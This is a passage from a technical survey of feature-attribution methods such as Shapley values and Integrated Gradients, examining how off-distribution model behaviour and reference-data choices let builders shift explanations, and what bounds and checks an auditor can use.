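$$\sup_{A,\,B}\ \frac{P_i(A)\,P_j(B)}{P_{ij}(A \times B)}\,\big(P_i(A) + P_j(B)\big) = \infty,$$

where $A$ is a set of values for feature $i$ and $B$ is a set of values for feature $j$. The fraction compares how often the two would occur together if the features were independent with how often they really do. The condition does not require extreme dependence. Two normally distributed features satisfy it if their correlation is above 1/3.

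A two-feature model with outputs between 0 and 1 illustrates the effect. Suppose one person in ten has a high value of feature 1, one in ten has a low value of feature 2, and only one in 100,000 has both. If the model's output for people with both rises from 0 to 1, one prediction in 100,000 changes. But when the marginal rule fixes only feature 1, at a high value, a tenth of its draws for feature 2 are low and land in the altered region. Feature 1's score therefore rises by about 0.05 for people with a high value of feature 1 and falls by about 0.05 for people with a low value of feature 2. Feature 2's score moves the opposite way. A test set would probably miss the change to the model, but the explanations change for a fifth of the population. If nobody had both values, no test set could detect the change, and the scores would shift by the same amount.

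In another example, the model is linear and has no altered region. Features 1 and 2 measure the same quantity, each with a small independent error, and all features average zero. The model is

$$f_\alpha = (1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3,$$

and its marginal attribution is $\big((1+\alpha)x_1,\ (1-\alpha)x_2,\ x_3\big)$. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, changing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 typically changes the predictions by about 0.014. For a record with both measurements close to 1, it changes the first two scores from about $(1, 1)$ to about $(2, 0)$.

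Two training runs could easily produce different values of $\alpha$, even if nobody intended to mislead. Miroshnikov and colleagues work for a US lender, and US law requires lenders to tell the people they turn down which attributes contributed to the decision. Retraining a model could change the reasons the lender gives while leaving nearly every decision the same.

This instability may not be a fault. With $\alpha = 1$ the model ignores feature 2, and marginal attribution correctly gives that feature zero. The models $f_0$ and $f_1$ are different functions that would disagree about anyone whose two measurements differed. The problem for an auditor is that she tests the model on one set of inputs but relies on scores that depend on another. Conditional attribution removes this mismatch but has its own drawbacks.

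### How far the scores can move

Lin and colleagues' work on robustness gives the auditor a way to limit the possible damage. Take a region of inputs where she has good reason to trust the model, such as the data support. For a coalition $S$, let $Q_S$ be the probability that a query lands in this region. Suppose two models $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ inside the region, and neither ever outputs a number larger than $B$ in absolute value. Lin and colleagues prove that

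$$|v_f(S) - v_g(S)| \le \varepsilon\, Q_S + 2B\,(1 - Q_S).$$

The second term covers the queries outside the region, where the models might differ by as much as their bounds allow. If the models output probabilities, we can use 1 instead of $2B$, because two probabilities differ by at most 1.

In the running example, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on the data support, so taking the support as the region gives $\varepsilon = 0$. When only feature 1 is known, half the queries are outside the support, so the bound is 1/2. Switching from model $x_1$ to model $x_2$ lowers $v(\{1\})$ from 1 to 1/2, a change equal to the bound.

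Applying this bound to every coalition in the Shapley formula limits the change in each score. If the two models agree inside the region and their outputs lie between 0 and 1, then

$$|\phi_i(f,x) - \phi_i(g,x)| \le \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S\,\big[(1 - Q_S) + (1 - Q_{S \cup \{i\}})\big],$$

where $w_S$ is the weight of coalition $S$ in the Shapley formula. In the running example the right-hand side is 1/2, and feature 1's score does move by 1/2.

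An auditor can use this inequality without knowing what the builder did, because she can count the queries outside the region herself. If at most 2% of each coalition's queries fall outside the region, the model's behavior there cannot have moved any score by more than 0.04. If half of every coalition's queries fell outside, the limit would be 1, which would not reassure her about a model that outputs probabilities, since those range only from 0 to 1.

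Lin and colleagues also prove a simpler bound on the whole list of scores:

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(g,x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\ \max_z |f(z) - g(z)|.$$

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the two attributions. With a fixed baseline or the marginal rule, the maximum covers every possible input. For the models $x_1$ and $x_2$, the bound is $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, but the attributions are 0.71 apart. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative.

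This second bound is most useful for small changes. If compressing a model with 100 features never changes an output by more than 0.001, the attribution moves by at most 0.02. But the 0.001 limit must also hold on inputs that do not occur, so the auditor cannot establish it by comparing the original and compressed models on real records.

### Why a path through real data is not enough

An obvious remedy for path methods is to route the path through realistic inputs. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several attempts to replace the straight line of Integrated Gradients with a better path. One, Enhanced Integrated Gradients, connects data points to their nearest neighbors and follows the shortest chain from the baseline to the explained input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) says this is meant to avoid computing gradients at off-distribution points. Another, Manifold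 Integrated Gradients, follows a curve within a learned approximation of the data. According to *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025), this keeps the explanations within the data distribution.

This is true of the points on the path, but not of the derivatives at those points. Let the two features vary continuously from 0 to 1 and always be equal, so that the data fill the diagonal of a square. Consider the model

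$$h = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1).$$

On the diagonal the second term is zero, so every choice of $c$ gives the same predictions on real data. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along the diagonal, and every point on it is a realistic input. The partial derivatives are $1-c$ and $c$, so

$$\mathrm{IG} = (1-c,\ c).$$

With $c = 0$, feature 1 gets all the credit, and with $c = 1$, feature 2 gets it all. With $c = 10$, the scores are $(-9, 10)$.

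The derivative $\partial h/\partial x_1$ measures the effect of changing feature 1 while feature 2 stays the same, which never happens in the data. Predictions on real inputs determine only the sum of the two derivatives, the rate of change along the diagonal. A different path does not solve this problem, because the diagonal is the only path through the data.

The same freedom to change a model without changing its predictions on natural inputs exists whenever the data occupy fewer dimensions than there are features. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains groups of models whose gradients are perpendicular to one another. The number of such models grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but many are irrelevant in practice because changing a gradient in directions that point away from the data does not affect predictions on natural inputs, although it does affect attributions.

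A model's derivatives can change a lot while its outputs barely change, as in the earlier ripple example. Bounded outputs therefore do not help here, although they do help with marginal attribution.

This can happen without anyone tampering with the model. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks in which training adjusts only the first layer and the data lie in a flat subspace, like the diagonal but with more dimensions. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

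Suppose there are $d$ input dimensions and the data leave $\ell$ of them unused, and that $k$ of the network's $m$ neurons are active at some point in the data subspace. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the perpendicular part of the gradient there has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half the neurons are active and the data leave half the dimensions unused, this is about 0.35. For two features on a diagonal, $\ell = 1$ and the theorem guarantees a probability of only 6%, but with hundreds of unused dimensions the result is nearly certain. Starting with smaller weights, or penalizing large weights enough during training, makes the perpendicular part smaller.

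For Integrated Gradients, the perpendicular part changes the individual scores but adds nothing to their sum as long as the baseline is also in the data subspace. Completeness can therefore hold exactly even when part of each score is left over from the random initial weights.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated images of handwritten digits with 1,024 pixels but only 10 underlying dimensions of variation, so they could calculate how much of a gradient points along the data, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A random direction would score about 0.1. The gradients of a normally trained network averaged 0.31, and training on deliberately perturbed images raised this to 0.68. Integrated Gradients aligned with the data better than the plain gradient on all six of their datasets, but a large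 part of its attributions still pointed away from the data.

Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier with no test errors can have gradients perpendicular to the data on nearly half of all inputs. Projecting the gradients onto the data removes the perpendicular part of the attribution, but it requires different axioms.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline affects how many queries are off-distribution and how much the builder can gain from them. In the running example, explaining $(1,1)$ relative to the real record $(0,0)$ takes four queries, one for each coalition, and two of them are off-distribution.

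A common alternative baseline is the average record, here $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. This is worse because no real record contains the value 1/2, so three of the four queries are off-distribution. It also weakens completeness, because the scores must now add up to $h(1,1) - h(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the builder can choose $h(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ as freely as $a$ and $b$.

With marginal attribution, half the records drawn as baselines are $(1,1)$, which is the explained input itself and produces no odd combinations.

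| Baseline for explaining $(1,1)$ | Sum of the scores | Share of queries off-distribution, counting coalitions equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The real record $(0,0)$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| The average record $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | $1 - h(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 3/4 |
| Records drawn from the data | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Using the average record as a baseline has also caused problems with real data. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) explained a model of Boston house prices that predicted 28.38 for one entry and 13.43 for the average record. Baseline Shapley ranked the local crime rate as the most important feature. One of its queries combined values in a way unlike anything in the data, and the model predicted a price of only 14.17 for it. Mase and colleagues believe that this unreliable prediction produced the high score. Their own method, which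 averages predictions over similar real entries, ranked crime among the least important features. This disagreement is weaker evidence of a problem than the strange prediction, because their method is a form of conditional attribution, which answers a different question, and the two rankings could differ even if every prediction were reliable.

A baseline of zeros can be worse than an average when zero is not a valid value for the input. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, recommends an average for such quantities, including density and permeability. It also advises reporting the baseline alongside the attribution, since different baselines can give uncorrelated results. On two problems, choosing a zero or an average baseline made no meaningful difference to its faithfulness scores, so a good score on such a test does not show that the baseline was suitable.

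A real record, or a sample of real records, is a better default baseline when available. The auditor should keep each record intact, as marginal attribution does here, because drawing each missing feature separately creates more impossible combinations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated explanations based on separate draws the clearest, but an explanation's clarity is little evidence that the inputs behind it are realistic.

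If Integrated Gradients uses real records as baselines, each line starts and ends at a real input but can still pass through regions with no real data.

### Measuring how often queries leave the data

An auditor who computes the scores herself can save every query and compare it with real records. She needs to look for both impossible and merely unusual combinations of feature values, because a check for one can miss the other.

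Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tests for unusual inputs with a threshold set to flag about 10% of held-out real records. If the test flags a much larger share of a method's queries, those queries do not resemble the data. Burger applied the test to queries that add random noise to the explained input, as LIME does, using two features with a correlation of 0.95. With noise as large as the features' own spread, the test flagged 67% of queries when the noise was independent between the two features, but 18% when it had the same correlation as the data.

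Breast-cancer measurements gave a similar result. For radius and perimeter, which are almost perfectly correlated, the test flagged 66% of queries with independent noise and 12% with correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, it flagged about 7% with either kind of noise.

In census data, about 73% of the noisy queries broke physical constraints whether or not the noise matched the data's correlations, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. Marginal attribution avoids such impossible values because it takes every value from a real record, but it can still combine values that cannot occur together.

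Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, look for such combinations using rules from the original database, for example that a person's age determines their life stage. They measure the fraction of coalitions that violate at least one rule. In a test with only age and life stage, this fraction was 31.8% for Kernel SHAP, a widely used way to estimate marginal attributions. On real datasets, the averages ranged from 64% to 93%, depending on the estimator and how many rules they included.

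The same test shows that a violation rate does not measure how much the scores are distorted. On real records, the model's output depended only on whether a person was over 50. Lee and colleagues then gradually increased its output on impossible combinations. The violation rate stayed at 31.8%, but life stage overtook age as the top feature for more and more people. If a model's outputs have known limits, the auditor can use the inequality above to convert the share of off-distribution queries into a bound on the scores. Without such limits, even a tiny share of these queries could change the scores substantially.

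Mase and colleagues use a simpler test with no list of rules. They call an input realistic if at least one real record is similar to it on every feature. At one setting of the similarity threshold, 86% of artificial Titanic passengers were realistic, compared with 90–96% of held-out real passengers. For Boston housing, only about 13% of artificial entries were realistic, compared with over 90% of real ones. Mase and colleagues drew each feature of the artificial records separately, so these figures probably overstate the problem for marginal attribution that uses intact records.

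They also split each score into a part from realistic inputs and a part from unrealistic ones. For one Titanic passenger, unrealistic inputs contributed a substantial part of the scores when the baseline was the average passenger, and much less when the baselines were real passengers. An auditor could use the same split to see which scores to distrust.

If an auditor has no good measure of how similar the queries are to real records, she can mix the two and train a classifier to tell them apart. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2022) uses this test for artificial data. If the classifier succeeds easily, the builder's model could in principle respond to the same differences.

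All these tests involve judgment. A flagged combination may be rare but legitimate, and the result depends on the threshold and on how the data represent each feature. Rules that software infers from a small dataset can also be wrong, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the auditor should choose the reference data

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the reference data changes the quantity the software estimates. More computing time will not make two explanations agree if they use different reference populations.

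In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained one credit-scoring prediction, for a borrower who had defaulted, using three reference populations. Monthly income was the most important feature when the reference was all borrowers or those who had repaid. When the reference was other defaulters, income mattered less than serious late payments and the share of available credit in use, and the score for credit use changed sign. All three explanations were correct, so a lender that chose the reference data could pick the most convenient one without falsifying anything.

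Inspecting the lender's data might not be enough to prevent this. In a second experiment, Woźnica and colleagues altered a heart-disease dataset while leaving the distribution of each feature almost unchanged, so an auditor who checked the data one column at a time would see nothing wrong. They then plotted the model's average output as one feature varied, with the other features drawn from the dataset. The plot showed a clear upward trend with the original data, but the trend disappeared with the altered data. That average is the marginal value function for a coalition of one feature, so a similar alteration could also change Shapley values.

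She should therefore decide which population her question is about, such as all applicants or only successful ones, and draw the records herself from a source the builder did not prepare. Repeating the calculation with several random samples from the same population would also show how much of the result is sampling noise.

If the sample is secret, the builder can't tailor the model to particular records, but can still change the model's outputs on every unrealistic combination of feature values. The explanation will use some of those outputs whichever records are in the sample.

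She can reduce the number of such combinations by choosing reference records that resemble the explained input. If she compares a 22-year-old applicant only with people aged 20 to 25, she will never query the model about a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. But she will learn little about the effect of age, because age hardly varies in the reference data. The more general remedy is to restrict the queries to realistic inputs. As Sarpong and Commey note, this requires an additional model of the data, which someone also has to check.

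## Choosing how to fill in missing features: guarantees that cannot be combined

The common advice is to query the model only on inputs that resemble the data. Sarpong and Commey repeat this advice in their July 2026 survey, both as the remedy for unrealistic inputs and as the defense against models built to fool SHAP. Yet for tabular data, such as loan records, they recommend interventional TreeSHAP, which computes marginal attributions, as the default.

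The conditional rule queries the model only on the data but breaks the dummy axiom, while the marginal rule satisfies the axiom but queries the model off the data. No method that satisfies completeness can give an auditor both protections.

### Conditional attribution in the running example

Every real record in the running example has $x_1 = x_2$. Once either feature is known to be 1, the conditional rule fills in the other as 1 too, so

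$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac12, \qquad v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = h(1,1) = 1.$$

The two-feature Shapley formula then gives

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\,(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

The scores don't depend on the outputs $a$ and $b$, because the rule never queries $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The builder therefore can't change either score by changing those outputs. But the scores are also $(1/4, 1/4)$ for the model $x_1$, so feature 2 gets half the credit even though the model ignores it.

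The more redundant columns the data contain, the less credit goes to the one the model uses. Suppose there are $n$ identical columns and the model uses only the first. Any one of them reveals the output, so whichever comes first in an order gets the whole 1/2, and each column scores $1/(2n)$. A builder can therefore shrink the score of a feature that matters by adding redundant columns that the model never reads. With ten identical columns, the score of the column the model uses drops from 1/2 to 1/20, whereas under the marginal rule it stays at 1/2. An auditor can easily spot identical columns and treat them as one feature, but may find it harder to notice that several different columns together reveal the same fact.

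Sundararajan and Najmi present a similar effect as a failure of linearity. They reuse the data from their dummy example and explain the rare record $(5,5)$. Scoring the models $x_1$ and $x_2^2$ separately, each with only its own feature, gives attributions of 4 and 22.5. Scoring their sum, $x_1 + x_2^2$, with both features gives each feature 13.25. Conditional attribution satisfies linearity if every model is scored with the same list of features, but adding an unused feature to the list changes the other scores.

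### Why the three guarantees conflict

The running example shows that no attribution method satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and strong implementation invariance together, so a better rule for filling in missing features would not resolve the conflict.

Take the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ at the explained input $(1,1)$. They have equal outputs on every real record, so strong invariance requires $\phi(f, x) = \phi(g, x)$. Feature 2 is globally inert in $f$ and feature 1 is globally inert in $g$, so the dummy axiom requires

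$$\phi_2(f, x) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_1(g, x) = 0.$$

Since the two models share their scores, both scores must be zero for both models. But completeness requires them to add up to 1/2.

The argument applies to any attribution method, because it doesn't use coalitions, paths, linearity or symmetry. The same contradiction arises even without identical columns, whenever two non-overlapping groups of features each determine the same quantity on all real records and the record being explained has a non-average value of that quantity. For example, a lender might store each applicant's length of employment in one column, and the job's start date and the application date in two others. One model can use the first column, and another can compute the length from the two dates.

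The three axioms don't conflict if every combination of feature values can occur. Models that agree on the data support then agree everywhere, and marginal attribution satisfies all three axioms. But when some combinations are extremely rare, models with very similar predictions can still get very different scores. In the earlier example of two noisy measurements of the same quantity, suppose a record has both measurements close to 1. Completeness and the dummy axiom give feature 1 a score of about 1 under the model $x_1$ and exactly 0 under the model $x_2$, although the two models' predictions typically differ by only 0.014. Under any method that satisfies these two axioms, this record's scores therefore change about 70 times as much as the predictions typically do.

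Something has to go, and each of the three axioms has a method that drops it:

| Axiom given up | Method | Scores for model $x_1$ | Scores for model $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong implementation invariance | Marginal attribution | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |
| Dummy | Conditional attribution | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Completeness | Conditional leave-one-out | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Leave-one-out is one of the methods that Lin and colleagues analyze alongside the Shapley value. It scores a feature by how much the output changes when that feature alone goes missing:

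$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

With the conditional rule, leave-one-out scores use only outputs on the data support, so strong invariance holds. The dummy axiom also holds, because if the model ignores feature $i$, the other features already fix its output. But any feature the others make redundant also scores zero, even if it is the only one the model uses, so a builder could erase a feature's score by adding a single copy of it. Leave-one-out is therefore a poor choice for an auditor who worries that features that matter will lose credit, and the serious dispute is between the first two rows.

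### The case for each rule

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule by treating attribution as a causal question about the model. To find out what an input does, we set it to a value and watch the output. Setting one input does not change the others, so the values drawn for the missing features should not depend on the known ones. Testing the model on an unrealistic combination of values is therefore legitimate, even if no applicant will ever have that combination.

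Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional attribution could lead a reviewer to wrongly conclude that a model responds to a feature forbidden by a fairness policy. Even when the developer has complied with the policy, the method may still give that feature a large score. Their example is a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model uses only three of its ten features, but conditional attribution gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Baseline Shapley gave those seven zero.

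Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) favor the conditional rule in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* because they have the opposite worry, that a builder can hide a model's dependence on a feature. If an applicant's sex can be computed exactly from the other features, the builder can replace it in the model with that computation. The new model gives every real applicant the same output as before, but its marginal score for sex is zero because it never reads the sex column.

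They tested a version of this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

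This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Frye and colleagues draw. The marginal score is correctly zero, because the altered network does not respond to the sex column, but it cannot show whether other columns stand in for sex. The conditional score reflects information about sex whether it comes from the sex column or from others, so it does not identify the source. Models that agree on all real records get the same conditional scores, whether they read sex directly, infer it from occupation and marital status, or use those columns for unrelated reasons.

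Frye and colleagues also show what the conditional rule measures when a model is as accurate as possible. If $f$ is the true probability of an outcome $y$ given all the features, then

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

so a coalition's value is the probability of the outcome given the known features alone. They checked the idea with survey data on drug use, in which a random forest predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features and computed Shapley values from the accuracies. The results matched the conditional attributions of the original forest, averaged over the data. This is good news for a researcher who wants to know which drugs go with LSD use. It is less useful to an auditor, because scores that mostly describe the data reveal less about what the builder did.

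Chen and colleagues advise using the marginal rule to explain the model and the conditional rule to explore the data, which resolves much of the dispute. But according to Yeh and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues treat the choice between two flawed rules as a serious concern about using Shapley values at all.

Having the right purpose does not protect the auditor from manipulation, though. If she chooses the marginal rule because she wants to know what the model uses, the scores still depend on $a$ and $b$. She might hope to detect tampering by computing both kinds of score and looking for a gap. In the running example, the marginal score of feature 1 exceeds its conditional score by

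$$\frac{1+a-b}{4} - \frac14 = \frac{a-b}{4}.$$

The ordinary model $x_1$ has a gap of 1/4, while a bizarre model with $a = b = 1000$ has none. A gap is worth reporting because it means the choice of rule matters for this record, but neither a gap nor its absence is evidence of whether someone tampered with the model.

### A 2026 theorem about rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. This result is separate from the three-axiom conflict, though it sounds similar. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

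In this setting, each feature has an overall importance in each model, such as its average absolute Shapley value across a dataset. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher importance in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model in the class, such as the models that a training procedure might produce from different random seeds.

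The theorem assumes what the paper calls the Rashomon property: for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model in the class gives $j$ more importance and another gives $k$ more. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the running example are such a pair under the marginal rule. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. Stability means that $j$ comes first for every model. But for the model that gives $k$ more importance, a faithful ranking must put $k$ first.

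Caraker and colleagues checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof of the main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The project contains 305 theorems and 16 further axioms, some of which describe how boosted trees distribute their splits among correlated features. Lean checks that the conclusions follow from these axioms, not that real trees obey them. For example, the axioms imply that the feature a tree model picks first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as a feature whose correlation with it is $\rho$. For $\rho = 0.9$ this ratio is 5.26, but the trees that Caraker and colleagues trained had ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on their depth.

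Caraker and colleagues point out that allowing ties avoids the ranking theorem, but it does not resolve the three-axiom conflict. Conditional attribution produces a tie in the running example, $(1/4, 1/4)$, and still breaks the dummy axiom for the model $x_1$. Stability is also much stricter than strong invariance. It requires a single ranking even for models that make different predictions on real records, whereas strong invariance applies only to models that agree on every real record.

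Caraker and colleagues argue that switching to conditional attribution does not help if two features have equal causal effects on the outcome and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Swapping the features in a model that favors one of them then produces an equally accurate model that favors the other. This step works only if at least one model gives the two features different conditional scores. No model in the running example does, but that example lies outside their setting, which requires a correlation below 1. Their experiments test the claim poorly because they use the SHAP package's interventional setting, which computes marginal attributions. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this setting does not exactly implement the conditional version.

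The instability is common, appearing in 68% of 77 public datasets. The proposed remedy is to retrain the model many times and average the importances. The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but an auditor judging one submitted model needs that model's scores. Retraining from scratch would also leave out any changes the builder made to the model after training.

### Small changes everywhere and large changes in rare regions

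Strong invariance covers only models that agree exactly on the data support. For models that nearly agree, Lin and colleagues prove that the conditional rule satisfies

$$|v_f(S) - v_g(S)| \le \max_{z \,\in\, \text{support}} |f(z) - g(z)|.$$

If two models' predictions differ by at most 0.01 everywhere on the support, their values $v(S)$ also differ by at most 0.01, and their Shapley values differ by at most 0.02.

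Yeh and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a builder can manipulate conditional attributions through regions where data are scarce. The two results measure the change in the model differently. Lin and colleagues take the largest difference anywhere on the support, however rare the input. Yeh and colleagues multiply the difference at each input by the probability density there, so that a large change to a rare input counts as small. They prove that no finite constant $T$ guarantees

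$$|v_f(S) - v_g(S)| \le T \max_z |f(z) - g(z)|\,p(z).$$

Their proof uses the model $x_1$ with two independent, normally distributed features, and the input to be explained is $(0, t)$ for a very large $t$. The altered model adds $C$ to the output wherever $x_2$ equals $t$, which raises $v(\{2\})$ from 0 to $C$. Increasing $t$ makes the density there as low as we like, so the weighted difference shrinks toward zero while the change in $v$ stays at $C$. Lin and colleagues' bound also allows a change of $C$ here, so the results are consistent.

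This is not a very convincing example of manipulation, because the alteration also changes the prediction being explained from 0 to $C$, and completeness then requires the scores to change. The earlier attack through a rare record at $(1,0)$ did not change the explained prediction, but it had almost no effect when outputs had to stay between 0 and 1.

Even when outputs are bounded, changing a model's output for very few people can cause large changes in the scores of someone with unusual feature values. Suppose one person in 1,000 has $x_1 = 1$, and $x_2$ is an independent coin flip. A model outputs 0 for everyone until its builder changes the output at $(1,0)$ to 1, which affects one person in 2,000. Someone at $(1,1)$ still gets a prediction of 0, but half the people with $x_1 = 1$ now have an output of 1, so $v(\{1\})$ rises from 0 to 1/2. That person's scores change from $(0, 0)$ to about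 $(0.25, -0.25)$. The marginal rule gives the same result because the features are independent.

The formula for a conditional average explains why. For features with discrete values, it implies

$$|v_f(S) - v_g(S)| \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - g(X)|}{P(X_S = x_S)}.$$

The numerator is the average change in the model's predictions, and the denominator is the share of people who have the known feature values. When few people have them, a tiny change to the model can change the ratio a lot. Yeh and colleagues instead propose Joint Baseline Shapley, which avoids this division by multiplying each output by the density of its input.

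The division cancels out when averaged over the whole population, so the average change in $v(S)$ is at most the average change in predictions. This means the builder can change the conditional scores a lot only for a small number of people. The marginal rule has no such limit. In the earlier example of correlated features, changing one prediction in 100,000 altered the marginal explanations for a fifth of the population. An auditor who computes conditional scores for an unusual applicant should therefore look at the model's predictions for other people who share the unusual values, few of whom will appear in a random test set.

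The conditional rule also has a weakness that involves no change to the model. Lin and colleagues show that it can be more sensitive to small differences between applicants. Suppose the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in its input. With a fixed baseline or the marginal rule, the same limit applies to $v(S)$. With the conditional rule, the limit becomes

$$L + 2BM,$$

where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. For two standardized normal features with a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives $M \approx 5$. With $B = 1$, the limit rises from $L$ to about $L + 10$. This is a worst case, but it means that two nearly identical applicants could get noticeably different explanations from an honest model.

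### Errors in estimating the conditional distribution

Errors in estimating the conditional averages can make the scores depend on $a$ and $b$ again. In the running example, suppose the estimate fills in a missing feature with the wrong value with probability $\delta$. At $(1,1)$ this gives $v(\{1\}) = 1 - \delta + \delta a$ and $v(\{2\}) = 1 - \delta + \delta b$, so the scores become

$$\phi_1 = \frac14 + \frac{\delta\,(a-b)}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac14 - \frac{\delta\,(a-b)}{2}.$$

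With $\delta = 0$ these are the exact conditional scores, and with $\delta = 1/2$ they are the marginal scores. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, an error rate of 2% moves each score by at most 0.01. If outputs have no limit, the builder can offset a small $\delta$ with a large $a$. For example, at the same 2% error rate, setting $a = 100$ and $b = 0$ moves each score by 1.

One estimate avoids unrealistic inputs entirely. It averages the model's outputs over the real records that match the explained input on all the known features. The difficulty is finding matches. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an explained record in which every value is unique in the dataset, which is common when features are continuous. As soon as any feature is known, the only match is the record itself, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit. Each of the $d$ features then gets the same score,

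$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{d},$$

regardless of what the model does. They note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give every feature the same score, including body mass index and sex. Whoever prepares the data could produce this result by storing more decimal places.

A natural fix is to count nearby records as matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and the attributions changed with the tolerance. They could not say how large the tolerance should be.

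Frye and colleagues propose two estimation methods that use machine learning. One trains a surrogate, a second model that takes only the known features as input and predicts the original model's output. Yeh and colleagues prove that the surrogate with the lowest possible squared error on a finite dataset reproduces the exact-match averages, so a very flexible surrogate produces the equal scores again. Restricting the surrogate's flexibility can prevent this, but then the scores depend partly on the restriction.

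Yeh and colleagues also object that the surrogate ignores how the model behaves on inputs outside the dataset, even though some of those inputs could occur and affect the true conditional average. This partly helps an auditor, because the builder cannot use impossible inputs to influence the surrogate. But a builder could tamper with the surrogate itself. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a surrogate on census data to lower the score for sex. Its predictions stayed the same on over 99% of the data, and its measured error did not rise. The auditor should therefore train the surrogate herself.

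The other estimate uses a generative model trained to fill in the missing features. Yeh and colleagues tried this on small photographs and found that the model also altered known parts of the image, such as the color of a bird or a dog's right ear, so the resulting scores partly explain an image different from the original. An auditor can check for this by comparing the known features before and after the missing ones are filled in, and can apply the earlier tests for unrealistic inputs to the completed records.

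Standard software for tree models does not solve the estimation problem. Sarpong and Commey suggest discussing conditional TreeSHAP alongside the interventional version when, for example, one column is a function of another. They describe the path-dependent algorithm as the conditional option, but that algorithm mixes the conditional and interventional rules according to the order of the tree's splits. Frye and colleagues concluded from the drug-use data that TreeSHAP does not compute conditional attributions. An auditor who relied on the path-dependent algorithm would lose the dummy axiom without gaining strong invariance.

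## Revised axioms that limit the influence of off-distribution behaviour

Completeness, the dummy axiom and strong implementation invariance cannot all hold at once, so anyone who wants to stop a builder from exploiting unrealistic inputs has to weaken one of them. Joint Baseline Shapley gives little weight to the model's output on unlikely inputs, ManifoldShap discards such inputs, and projected gradients leave out directions in which the data never vary. In theory, all three protect the scores from changes off the data support, but all three can also give credit to features that the model does not use.

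### Joint Baseline Shapley

Most attribution axioms apply to scores. Yeh and colleagues apply theirs to the value function, which now depends on the data density $p$ as well as the model. For discrete features, $p(z)$ is simply the probability of the input $z$. With a fixed baseline $x'$, they list seven axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires of the value function |
| --- | --- |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of models has the weighted sum of their values, and so does a weighted sum of densities |
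| Symmetry | If $f$, $p$, $x$ and $x'$ are all symmetric in features $i$ and $j$, adding $i$ to a coalition has the same effect as adding $j$ |
| Dummy | If neither $f$ nor $p$ depends on feature $i$, then $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ |
| Null player | $v(\varnothing)$ depends only on $f(x')$ and $p(x')$ |
| Completeness | $v(N) - v(\varnothing) = f(x)\,p(x) - f(x')\,p(x')$ |
| Set relevance | $v(S)$ depends only on $f$ and $p$ at inputs that share the known values $x_S$ |
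| Robustness | If $\lvert f(z) - g(z)\rvert\,p(z) \le \varepsilon$ for every $z$, then $\lvert v_f(S) - v_g(S)\rvert \le T\varepsilon$ for some constant $T$ |

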